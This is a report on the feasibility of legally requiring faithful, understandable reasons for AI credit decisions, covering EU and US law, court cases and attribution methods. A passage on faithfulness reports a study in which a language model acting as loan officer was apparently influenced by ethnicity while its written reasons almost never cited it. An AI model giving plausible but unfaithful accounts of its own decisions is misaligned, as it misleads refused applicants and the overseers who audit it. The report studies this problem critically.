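# Requiring AI systems to give reasons people can understand: feasibility and cost

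## What a rationale is and who needs one

Banks, employers and public agencies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. A *rationale* is an understandable statement of why such a system produced a particular output, such as why it rated an applicant a bad credit risk or rejected a job application. Several laws now give the people affected a right to such reasons. How much these laws can reasonably require depends on whether anyone can get true reasons out of the system, which is difficult, starting with the form of its output.

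### Why an output comes without reasons

The core of an AI system is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The *developer*, the organisation that builds the system, sets the weights by training, which adjusts them until the function's outputs fit many past examples. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people, then feeds in new cases. A credit-scoring model takes in facts about an applicant and outputs a number, typically the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The lender picks a cut-off and refuses anyone above it. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes in text and outputs text.

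An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a reader can recover the reasons from the formula itself. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone with some training can see what each fact contributed.

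Neural networks, including language models, do not allow this. They pass the input through many layers, each of which recombines the previous layer's results in a non-linear way, so a weight deep inside the network does not correspond to anything a borrower would recognise, such as debt or income. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls any system a "black box" if its inner workings are opaque or inaccessible to human understanding. The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* notes that systems for tasks such as image and speech recognition can work with hundreds of thousands or even millions of dimensions, a scale at which conventional methods of interpretation fail. Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) asked what hope there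 was of explaining the weights of a multilayer network. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the reasoning of language models as unclear to their users, and calls explanations simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of what happens inside the models.

A deployer who wants reasons therefore has to do something extra to get them. Staff of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, and of the Bank of England describe two ways to do this in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019). The firm can choose an interpretable model from the start, perhaps giving up some accuracy, or it can keep the complex model and run a separate procedure afterwards to estimate which factors drove each output. That estimate is called a *post hoc explanation*. A language model will write out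 reasons whenever a user asks, but they come from the same opaque process as the rest of its output, so someone still has to check whether they are true.

### A refused loan

Two people apply to a hypothetical lender that refuses anyone with more than €20,000 of existing debt, and anyone who has both under 12 months in their job and a monthly income under €3,000.

| | When it counts against the applicant | Refused applicant | Accepted applicant |
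|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | above €20,000 | €25,000 | €10,000 |
| Time in the job | under 12 months, if income is also low | 8 months | 36 months |
| Monthly income | under €3,000, if time in the job is also short | €2,400 | €3,500 |

The lender has two independent grounds for the refusal. A debt of €25,000 is over the limit, which is enough by itself. Eight months in the job together with €2,400 a month would also be enough, whatever the debt. Neither ground applies to the comparison applicant. Real scoring models are far more complicated, but this one is simple enough that anyone can check by hand whether a stated reason for the refusal is true.

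### One decision or the whole system

A brochure that printed the lender's rule would describe how the system treats everybody. A letter stating that the applicant's debt of €25,000 is above the limit of €20,000 explains one decision. The ICO calls the first a *global* explanation and the second a *local* one. An applicant can work out the local explanation from the global one when the rule is this short, but usually not when the model is large. The two explanations can even emphasize different factors. Górski imagines a model that gives income half of the total weight across all cases, while credit history decides one particular case.

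Organisations may be tempted to give a general description instead of reasons for a particular decision, because a general description is much easier to supply. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) gives the example of an online retailer that tells customers at sign-up it will use past behaviour, transaction history and a soft credit check to decide whether to offer them credit. That summary is accurate, but it applies equally to the customers the retailer accepts and the ones it turns down, so nobody can learn from it why they were turned down. A companion page on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), therefore also requires the organisation, once it has made a decision, to give information about the actual outcome and the aspects of the person's case that influenced it. Both pages are drafts that the ICO put out for consultation in March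 2026. They will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### Explaining and justifying

An applicant who learns that the debt limit is €20,000 may well ask why it is set there, which is a request for a justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) defines an explanation as an account of the main reasons or factors that led to a decision, and a justification as an account of why the decision is right and just. It treats the explanation as one part of the justification. For the loan, a justification might add that borrowers with debts above the limit have defaulted much more often, and that the law allows lenders to consider this. The applicant can accept the explanation that their €25,000 debt is over the limit and still dispute the justification.

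Górski thinks that consumers need a justification for a decision, and that technical explanations mostly don't meet their needs. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons they can offer in its defence). People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects the two, not to report their mood or which neurons fired when they decided the case. By analogy, a bank should give a refused applicant the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions and the chain of reasoning, and leave out the model's weights and formulas.

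This seems right about what an applicant can read. But Górski acknowledges a drawback of the analogy with judges, which is that personal bias and intuition can shape a judge's decision without appearing in the written reasons. Courts tolerate this partly because nobody can rerun a judge on the same case with one fact changed, whereas a deployer can do that with a model. If the law required only a justification, a lender could write a respectable defence of almost any refusal without looking at what the model had computed. The justification therefore has to build on an account of what drove the output.

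### Faithful and plausible

A rationale is *faithful* if it reports what drove the output. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflated the two. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Usage still varies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that other authors use "faithfulness" to mean whether a model's output sticks to the material the user supplied.

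An experiment with loan applications shows that a rationale can have one of the two properties without the other. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers and gave them pairs of applications that differed in a single attribute. In one pair, the applicant was a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 who wanted to buy a motorcycle. He was described as Caucasian in one version and African American in the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected the Caucasian applicant, reasoning that the income was "exceptionally high for a janitor" and might point to fraud. It approved the African American applicant, describing the same income as "a strong income level".

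Someone who saw only the rejection would probably find it sensible, since the income is odd for a janitor. But the model did not treat the same income and job as a problem in the other version. A single pair proves little, because language models are partly random and might reach different decisions on two identical applications. The full set of 1,490 pairs is stronger evidence. The model approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often, and where the decision changed, its reasoning cited ethnicity as a factor only 1.7% of the time. Another language model wrote the variations and may sometimes have altered more than ethnicity. Even so, ethnicity very likely changed some of these decisions, and the stated reasons almost never mentioned it.

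Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people act on it. Their example is a judge who relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Given such an explanation, the rejected janitor might collect payslips to prove his income, which would do nothing about whatever had actually decided his case. Reading more carefully would not protect him. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people cannot judge from an explanation whether it is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not have needed the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), see a particular danger in *self-explanations*, the accounts that language models give of their own answers. They argue that the way developers train these models makes such accounts plausible by default but does not ensure that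 they are faithful.

A rationale can also help users make better decisions without revealing anything about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation of a complex model is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and for some inputs it will be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. Complete faithfulness is easy to achieve for the invented lender's rule, but a law that required it of every neural network would probably be impossible to meet.

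### Four readers

The most obvious reader is the applicant, who can use a rationale in two ways. One is to contest the refusal. The ICO's draft lists what a person might need to challenge an automated loan decision: what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. If the lender's file shows €25,000 of debt and the applicant has already repaid half of it, these details let the applicant spot the mistake. The other use is to change the outcome next time, which requires knowing which changes would affect the decision and which of them are possible. In Górski's example, an applicant cannot become younger but can cancel some credit cards. A change that the person can make and that would reverse the decision is called *recourse*. According to the FCA article, even sophisticated borrowers would probably prefer a short summary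 of what drove their own case to a full account of the model.

A loan officer who uses the system's output has to decide how far to rely on it. A rationale should help the officer notice when the output is wrong, so it should also convey how uncertain the output is. The officer may also have to pass the reasons on to the applicant. If the applicant asks for a human review, then under the ICO's draft the reviewer should have the data the system used, any new evidence from the applicant and the authority to change the decision.

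The deployer's own checkers, such as the manager accountable for the model and the internal auditors, care less about any single refusal than about whether the model makes economic sense, whether its predictions rest on statistical quirks or faulty data, and whether it treats people differently because of race or gender. They need rationales from many decisions, in far more technical detail than an applicant would tolerate, and a record of how the system reached each decision. Rationales may currently serve these readers best. Górski reports, from a study of banks and their supervisors, that financial institutions use interpretability mainly to improve their models and support internal development, with little attention to the customer.

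A regulator wants evidence that all of this works, meaning that someone is accountable and that the reasons suit the decision and the people who receive them. The regulator can judge from the letter to the applicant whether the reasons are clear, but needs access to the model, or at least to records of its inputs and outputs, to judge whether they are faithful.

A single text is unlikely to serve all four. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation, which an organisation can combine to suit the decision and the audience. It is part of guidance that, according to *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance* (Hackston, 2021), the ICO wrote with The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and published in May 2020. The guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code.

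| Type | What it covers | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | the reasons that led to the decision | debt above the limit; a short time in the job combined with a low income |
| Responsibility | who develops and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | the team that reconsiders refusals |
| Data | what data went into the decision, and how | the three figures and where the lender got them |
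| Fairness | steps to avoid bias, and whether this person received equal treatment | whether someone with the same figures but another ethnicity would get the same answer |
| Safety and performance | accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | how often the lender's predictions turn out right |
| Impact | effects on the person and on society | what a refusal would mean, ideally explained before the person applies |

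Only the rationale type explains why the lender refused. It is also the hardest to supply for a complex model, because the other five depend largely on records and tests that a well-run organisation can produce even if no one understands the model's inner workings. How far the law can require it depends on whether developers and deployers can produce faithful reasons, whether people can use them, and what they cost.

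## What existing laws require an explanation to contain

Lenders had to give reasons long before any of them used neural networks. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused borrowers to reasons since the 1970s. In the European Union (EU), borrowers can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, on the new Consumer Credit Directive and perhaps on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. Colorado and California have also passed rules on automated decisions of many kinds. For a loan refusal, these provisions matter most:

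| Provision | Who explains to whom | Trigger | Required content | Must it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | the organisation responsible for the decision, to the person affected | a request about a solely automated decision with significant effects | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | yes, according to the EU's highest court |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | lender to consumer | a request, if the credit assessment involved automated processing of personal data | the assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | not expressly |
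| AI Act, Article 13 | developer to deployer | supply of a high-risk system | what the deployer needs to interpret the output | yes, the instructions must be correct |
| AI Act, Article 86 | deployer to the person affected | a decision based on a high-risk system's output, with significant adverse effects | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | not expressly |
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 (US) | lender to applicant | a refusal or other adverse action | the specific principal reasons | yes |

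### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

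Article 15(1)(h) requires the *controller*, the organisation responsible for how the personal data are used, to provide on request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, along with its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to give the same information without being asked, around the time they obtain the data. Under Article 12, controllers must use concise, intelligible and plain language. They normally have a month to answer a request.

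None of these articles mentions an explanation of the decision. That phrase appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but is not binding by itself. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) thought the GDPR would still create a right to explanation in effect. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted such a right in the binding text, but the final version left it out. They also argued that controllers give the information under Articles 13 and 14 before making any decision, so they can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so on this reading it presumably requires no more than that, and a lender could send a refused applicant a general description of its system without giving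 reasons for the refusal.

Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. A person can make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when reasons specific to the case exist. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide who owed the information, and later took much the same view.

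### When a credit agency supplies the score

Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency instead of computing their own. In *SCHUFA Holding*, which the CJEU decided in December 2023, a lender had turned down an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions and that it only informed them.

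The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the credit agency would owe applicants no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The ruling leaves room to argue about how strongly a particular lender draws on a score. If a loan officer weighs the score against payslips and bank statements, the decision may be a human one, and the applicant may have no right to information under Article 15(1)(h). There is also a dispute about which refusals are significant enough to count. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR* (2025), an Austrian consumer association has sued an online shop that uses credit ratings to decide who may pay later or in instalments, and the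 CJEU must now decide whether refusing a customer these options is an automated decision under the GDPR.

### The €10 phone contract

The leading judgment on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK more than it already had.

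Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian federal court ruled against the company in 2019. The Vienna city authority, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing more. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the CJEU what the company had to hand over.

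The Vienna court had already consulted an expert, who wanted disclosure of CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead considered the purpose of the information, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The court therefore found in Article 15(1)(h) "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The controller has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach that result. The ruling largely ended the dispute that Goodman and Flaxman had begun, at least for decisions within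 Article 22.

Article 12 requires an explanation to be concise and intelligible. In the court's view, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement, so handing over the algorithm is not enough. The expert's list would therefore have failed if the company had simply sent it to CK. The court also rejected complexity as an excuse, so a controller that chooses a model with millions of weights has the same duty to explain as one that uses a short formula.

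The court's one suggestion about what would be enough was that a national court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it tells the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a *counterfactual explanation*. In the invented loan case, the lender could write that it would have approved the loan if the debt had been no more than €20,000 and the applicant had also had either 12 months in the job or an income of at least €3,000.

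The lender would have to choose its variations carefully. The applicant would still fail on income and time in the job if only the debt were cut to €10,000, and would still have too much debt if only the income were raised to €3,500. The lender could truthfully report that no single change would have helped, and the applicant might wrongly conclude that neither debt nor income had mattered. The CJEU did not specify which variations a controller should report, or how many.

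### Accuracy and trade secrets

The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible but untrue account of the decision is not enough. If the invented lender blamed the refusal on the applicant's postcode, which its rule ignores, it would breach Article 15(1)(h) even if the letter sounded sensible. The explanation must also address a mismatch of the kind CK found. According to the CJEU, if the actual assessment was what the Vienna court believed, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why it differed from the result the company had communicated.

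The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to check that the decision was really based on it. The CJEU did not include this requirement in its answer. It observed that people can check their personal data under a different part of Article 15, but this only helps with errors in the input. A refused applicant could correct a wrong debt figure this way without learning whether the debt affected the refusal.

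If a controller believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR requires this weighing to be done case by case, and therefore precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company can still keep its formula from the person, but only if the authority or court agrees.

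According to the English text of the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how the controller used those data. The release is not binding, but the addition fits the ruling, since a list of inputs alone would not explain the controller's procedure.

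### The new rule for consumer credit

Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026, through the national laws that put it into effect. On request, a lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Because the processing need only be involved in the assessment, a lender can no longer avoid this duty by showing that an officer made the final decision. As Górski sets out, the explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer may also respond and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

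The directive limits the reasons a lender may have for its decision. Under Article 18(3), the assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Górski mentions research on scoring people by their social networks. A lender that truthfully explained a refusal on that basis might be admitting that it broke the rule, so some lenders will have a motive to give an untrue explanation. Article 18(8) doesn't expressly require accuracy, but courts will probably read that requirement into it after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since a description of an assessment that never took place would hardly count as an explanation.

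### The AI Act

The AI Act sets separate duties for the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Article 13 requires the developer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to give them correct and clear instructions. Górski notes that the article does not directly concern the relationship with consumers. It could still help them, because a lender that has bought its scoring system may be unable to explain a refusal without the developer's cooperation.

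Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not a human was involved in making it. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

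A lender could describe the system's role by writing that it scored the application and that an officer followed the score. It is unclear whether the main elements of the decision also include the factors behind the score. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, thinks *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should guide the answer, since both laws require something "meaningful". Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for explanations to include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. BEUC also wants official guidelines to make deployers explain decisions without waiting for a request.

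Two sets of questions about Article 86 have reached the CJEU. The first, published as *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), comes from a Bulgarian court hearing a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel and a consumer. According to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the court's questions include whether it can order a company to produce its source code and whether the consumer can demand the algorithm. In the second case, reported by EU Law Radar, a court asks whether the duty is met if an expert has verified the output using professional skill and experience. An expert's approval might help to justify a decision, but it would not tell the person affected what had driven it.

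Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed other parts of the Act. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave that date before the Act was amended. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). For the systems listed in Annex III, the omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, including Article 13, until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date also stayed the same.

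The right to an explanation in Article 86 may not yet help anyone in practice. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a lender can argue that no system legally has that status yet. Article 111(2), as amended, is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed rules apply, the Act binds its operators, including deployers, only once the design changes significantly after that date. On a literal reading, a private lender using today's scoring model has no duty under Article 86 until at least December 2027, or after that unless the design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030. A borrower could reply that the preamble presents this grace period mainly as relief for developers, and that a right to an explanation requires no redesign, but the wording favours the lender. In May,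 before the omnibus, Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither case could yet succeed on Article 86.

Sources also disagree about whether Article 86 covers credit scoring. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. But Article 86(3) grants the right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that the article does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers it. BEUC lists credit among the decisions that consumers need explained, but accepts in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does.

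Górski's conclusion holds for an ordinary consumer loan, but not for all credit. Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that another law provides the right to an explanation, so it can still apply where other laws don't. The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover mortgages, and the GDPR right may not apply if a loan officer refuses a mortgage after treating the score as one consideration among several. Article 86 could then be the applicant's best claim to an explanation.

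### Principal reasons in American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, partly to make it harder for lenders to discriminate and partly so that applicants could learn where they fell short and correct mistakes. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). They apply whether a person or a computer made the decision, so American courts do not need to determine how heavily a lender relied on a score.

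Under section 1002.9, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses the application, it must either include the reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The duty also covers other adverse actions, such as closing an account. The statement of reasons must be specific and give the *principal reasons* for the action. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

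In its official interpretation of the regulation, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This applies even when the applicant may not see how a factor, such as "age of automobile", relates to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

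One of Regulation B's sample forms lists common reasons for the lender to tick. If the invented lender operated in the United States, it could accurately tick "Length of employment". "Excessive obligations in relation to income" would not describe the problem with the €25,000 debt, because this lender applies the same €20,000 limit whatever the applicant earns. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would also be wrong, because the lender never compared income with the size of the loan. Under the form's instructions, the lender may not tick the nearest box when it does not describe the factor actually used. It would have to write in its own wording, perhaps "amount of existing debt" and "monthly income". It would not have to disclose either threshold, or that income counted only because the applicant had been in the job for less than a year.

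A lender that buys a score from another company still has this duty. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose the score they used and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. Under the official interpretation, those factors do not replace the lender's own reasons for refusing. For example, late payments might have lowered the score, while the lender refused the applicant because of insufficient collateral.

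### The circulars on complex models

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which state how it interprets the law. In the first, from May 2022, it said that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons even if its algorithm is too complex or opaque for the lender to identify them. In a footnote, it added that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In effect, a lender was not supposed to use a model for credit decisions if it could not check the explanations.

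The second circular, from September 2023, was about the sample form. Lenders had begun to use data that the form's writers had not anticipated, such as where customers shop. The bureau warned that a lender that lowered someone's credit limit because of their spending would probably need to disclose more than "purchasing history", for instance the type of business or goods involved. Similarly, if an algorithm refused an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough.

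In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. The circulars had only interpreted the law, so the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretation still stand. Lenders must still give specific principal reasons that accurately describe the factors they used, nothing in the text exempts complex models, and applicants can still sue. The regulation excuses an inadvertent error, such as a clerical or electronic one, if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent it, but a method that routinely picks the wrong reasons would be hard to defend as inadvertent.

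There is no longer a current official statement that lenders must validate post hoc explanations. A lender that never validates them can now argue that using a standard method was enough. That argument is weak, because a lender cannot know that a reason is accurate without some way to check it. But the lender's legal risk depends on whether someone brings a case, and an applicant who receives a wrong but believable reason has little cause to question it.

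### An open standard or a list of reasons

"Meaningful information" is an open standard. It lets a court consider what the person needs the information for and adapt to techniques that lawmakers had not heard of. The GDPR does not mention counterfactual explanations, but the CJEU could endorse them without any change to the text. The open standard also creates uncertainty. CK won a final order in 2019 but did not learn what it required, even in general terms, until 2025, and the case then still had to go back to the court in Vienna. In the meantime, a company that wanted to comply could not be sure what to write.

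Regulation B is much easier to follow. A bank examiner can see within seconds whether a refusal letter contains specific reasons or a forbidden phrase. Lenders can automate the process, and applicants receive the reasons, or notice of their right to them, without needing to know about data protection law. But the refused applicant in the example could receive a lawful notice that lists debt, length of employment and income, and still not know that reducing the debt to €20,000 would not change the decision unless one of the other two also changed. American law also gives applicants no general right to have a person reconsider the decision, whereas the GDPR provides that right for automated decisions based on a contract or consent.

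The two approaches are more alike on accuracy than they seem. Both require the controller or lender to report what it actually used, and the applicant has to take this largely on trust. Regulation B also suggests how to select the reasons from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Both methods are acceptable, but they can pick out different factors for the same person, so a lender that must give specific reasons still has some choice about which ones to give.

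## How reasons are derived from a scoring model

A lender that has to give reasons can get them from its scoring model in four main ways. It can use a model simple enough to read, divide the score among the inputs, search for changes that would have reversed the decision, or work out which facts were enough to guarantee the decision. For the invented loan refusal, all four methods produce true statements, but they leave out different things, and an applicant could draw a wrong conclusion from some of them.

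### Reading a scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, in which each fact about the applicant is worth a fixed number of points and the total determines the outcome. In a conventional scorecard, as described in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), the lender sorts each characteristic into categories, such as ranges of debt, and gives each category a value based on how common it is among borrowers who defaulted compared with those who did not. A logistic regression gives each characteristic a weight, and the points for a category are its value times that weight.

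The invented lender could turn its rule into a scorecard that gives 2 penalty points for debt above €20,000, 1 for under 12 months in the job and 1 for an income under €3,000. It would refuse anyone with 2 points or more. The scorecard gives the same answer as the original rule for every applicant, because high debt alone adds 2 points, while short job tenure and low income add 2 only together. The refused applicant has 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points and the accepted applicant has none. Anyone can see from the sum why the first applicant was refused, and that after paying off the debt the applicant would still have 2 points and be refused again.

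A scorecard is readable because the points for one fact do not depend on the others. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, using 85% of a credit limit gets the same number of points in a fifteen-year file without late payments as in a two-year file with recent ones. Many newer credit models are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. These models can treat the same 85% as worse in one file than in the other, so it no longer has a fixed number of points. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the American bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) write that finding the reasons is straightforward when a model adds up separate contributions, but becomes difficult when the factors interact, even for linear models.

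### Attribution

An *attribution* is a number that measures how much one input contributed to the output. The best-known way to calculate attributions is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. To explain a loan refusal, the lender first picks a *baseline*, an applicant or group of applicants for comparison. It then replaces the baseline's facts with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the output. Because the changes depend on the order of replacement, the lender repeats this for every order and averages the changes for each input.

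With the accepted applicant as the baseline (€10,000 of debt, 36 months in the job, €3,500 a month), there are six orders:

| Order of replacement | Replacement that turns acceptance into refusal |
|---|---|
| debt, tenure, income | debt |
| debt, income, tenure | debt |
| tenure, debt, income | debt |
| tenure, income, debt | income |
| income, debt, tenure | debt |
| income, tenure, debt | tenure |

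In the fourth row, the first replacement produces an applicant with €10,000 of debt, 8 months in the job and an income of €3,500 a month, whom the lender would accept. Lowering the income to €2,400 then triggers the refusal, so changing the debt afterwards makes no difference. Debt triggers the refusal in four of the six orders, and tenure and income in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for debt and 1/6 each for tenure and income.

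The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all n facts, and S is any set of facts that does not include fact j. The term v(S) is the model's output when the facts in S come from the refused applicant and the rest come from the baseline. The output is 1 for refusal and 0 for acceptance. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before j. For debt, the empty set has a weight of 1/3, {tenure} and {income} have 1/6 each, and {tenure, income} has 1/3. Adding debt changes the output in only the first three cases, so debt's value is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. Adding tenure changes the output only when S is {income}, so tenure's value is 1/6.

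The three values add up to 1, the whole difference between refusal and acceptance. If the lender explained the penalty points instead of the decision, debt would account for 2 of the 4 points and the other two facts for 1 each, giving values of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both sets of values are correct, because they divide up different outputs.

SHAP, a widely used toolkit based on Shapley values, normally compares the applicant with a sample of the training data instead of a single person. The number of sets of facts doubles with each additional fact, so programs usually estimate the values for models that use many facts.

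Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines it as a method in which a program generates artificial applicants near the real one, runs the model on each and fits a linear equation to the results. The weights in that equation are the explanation. The user has to decide what counts as near. If the artificial applicants all have debts between €23,000 and €27,000, the invented lender refuses every one of them and all the weights are zero. If their debts range from €15,000 to €35,000, and their tenures and incomes also fall on both sides of the lender's limits, then debt, tenure and income all get nonzero weights.

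### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for a counterfactual explanation into an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

The real applicant is x, the altered version is x′, and the model is f. The first term is large when the output for x′ is far from the desired output y′, and the second term, d, measures how far x′ is from x. The program searches for the x′ with the smallest total, raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. Starting the search from different points can produce several counterfactuals for the same person.

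A change in euros can't be added directly to a change in months, so Wachter and colleagues suggest first dividing each by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people in the data typically differ on that fact. They then add the results, which favours answers that change only a few facts.

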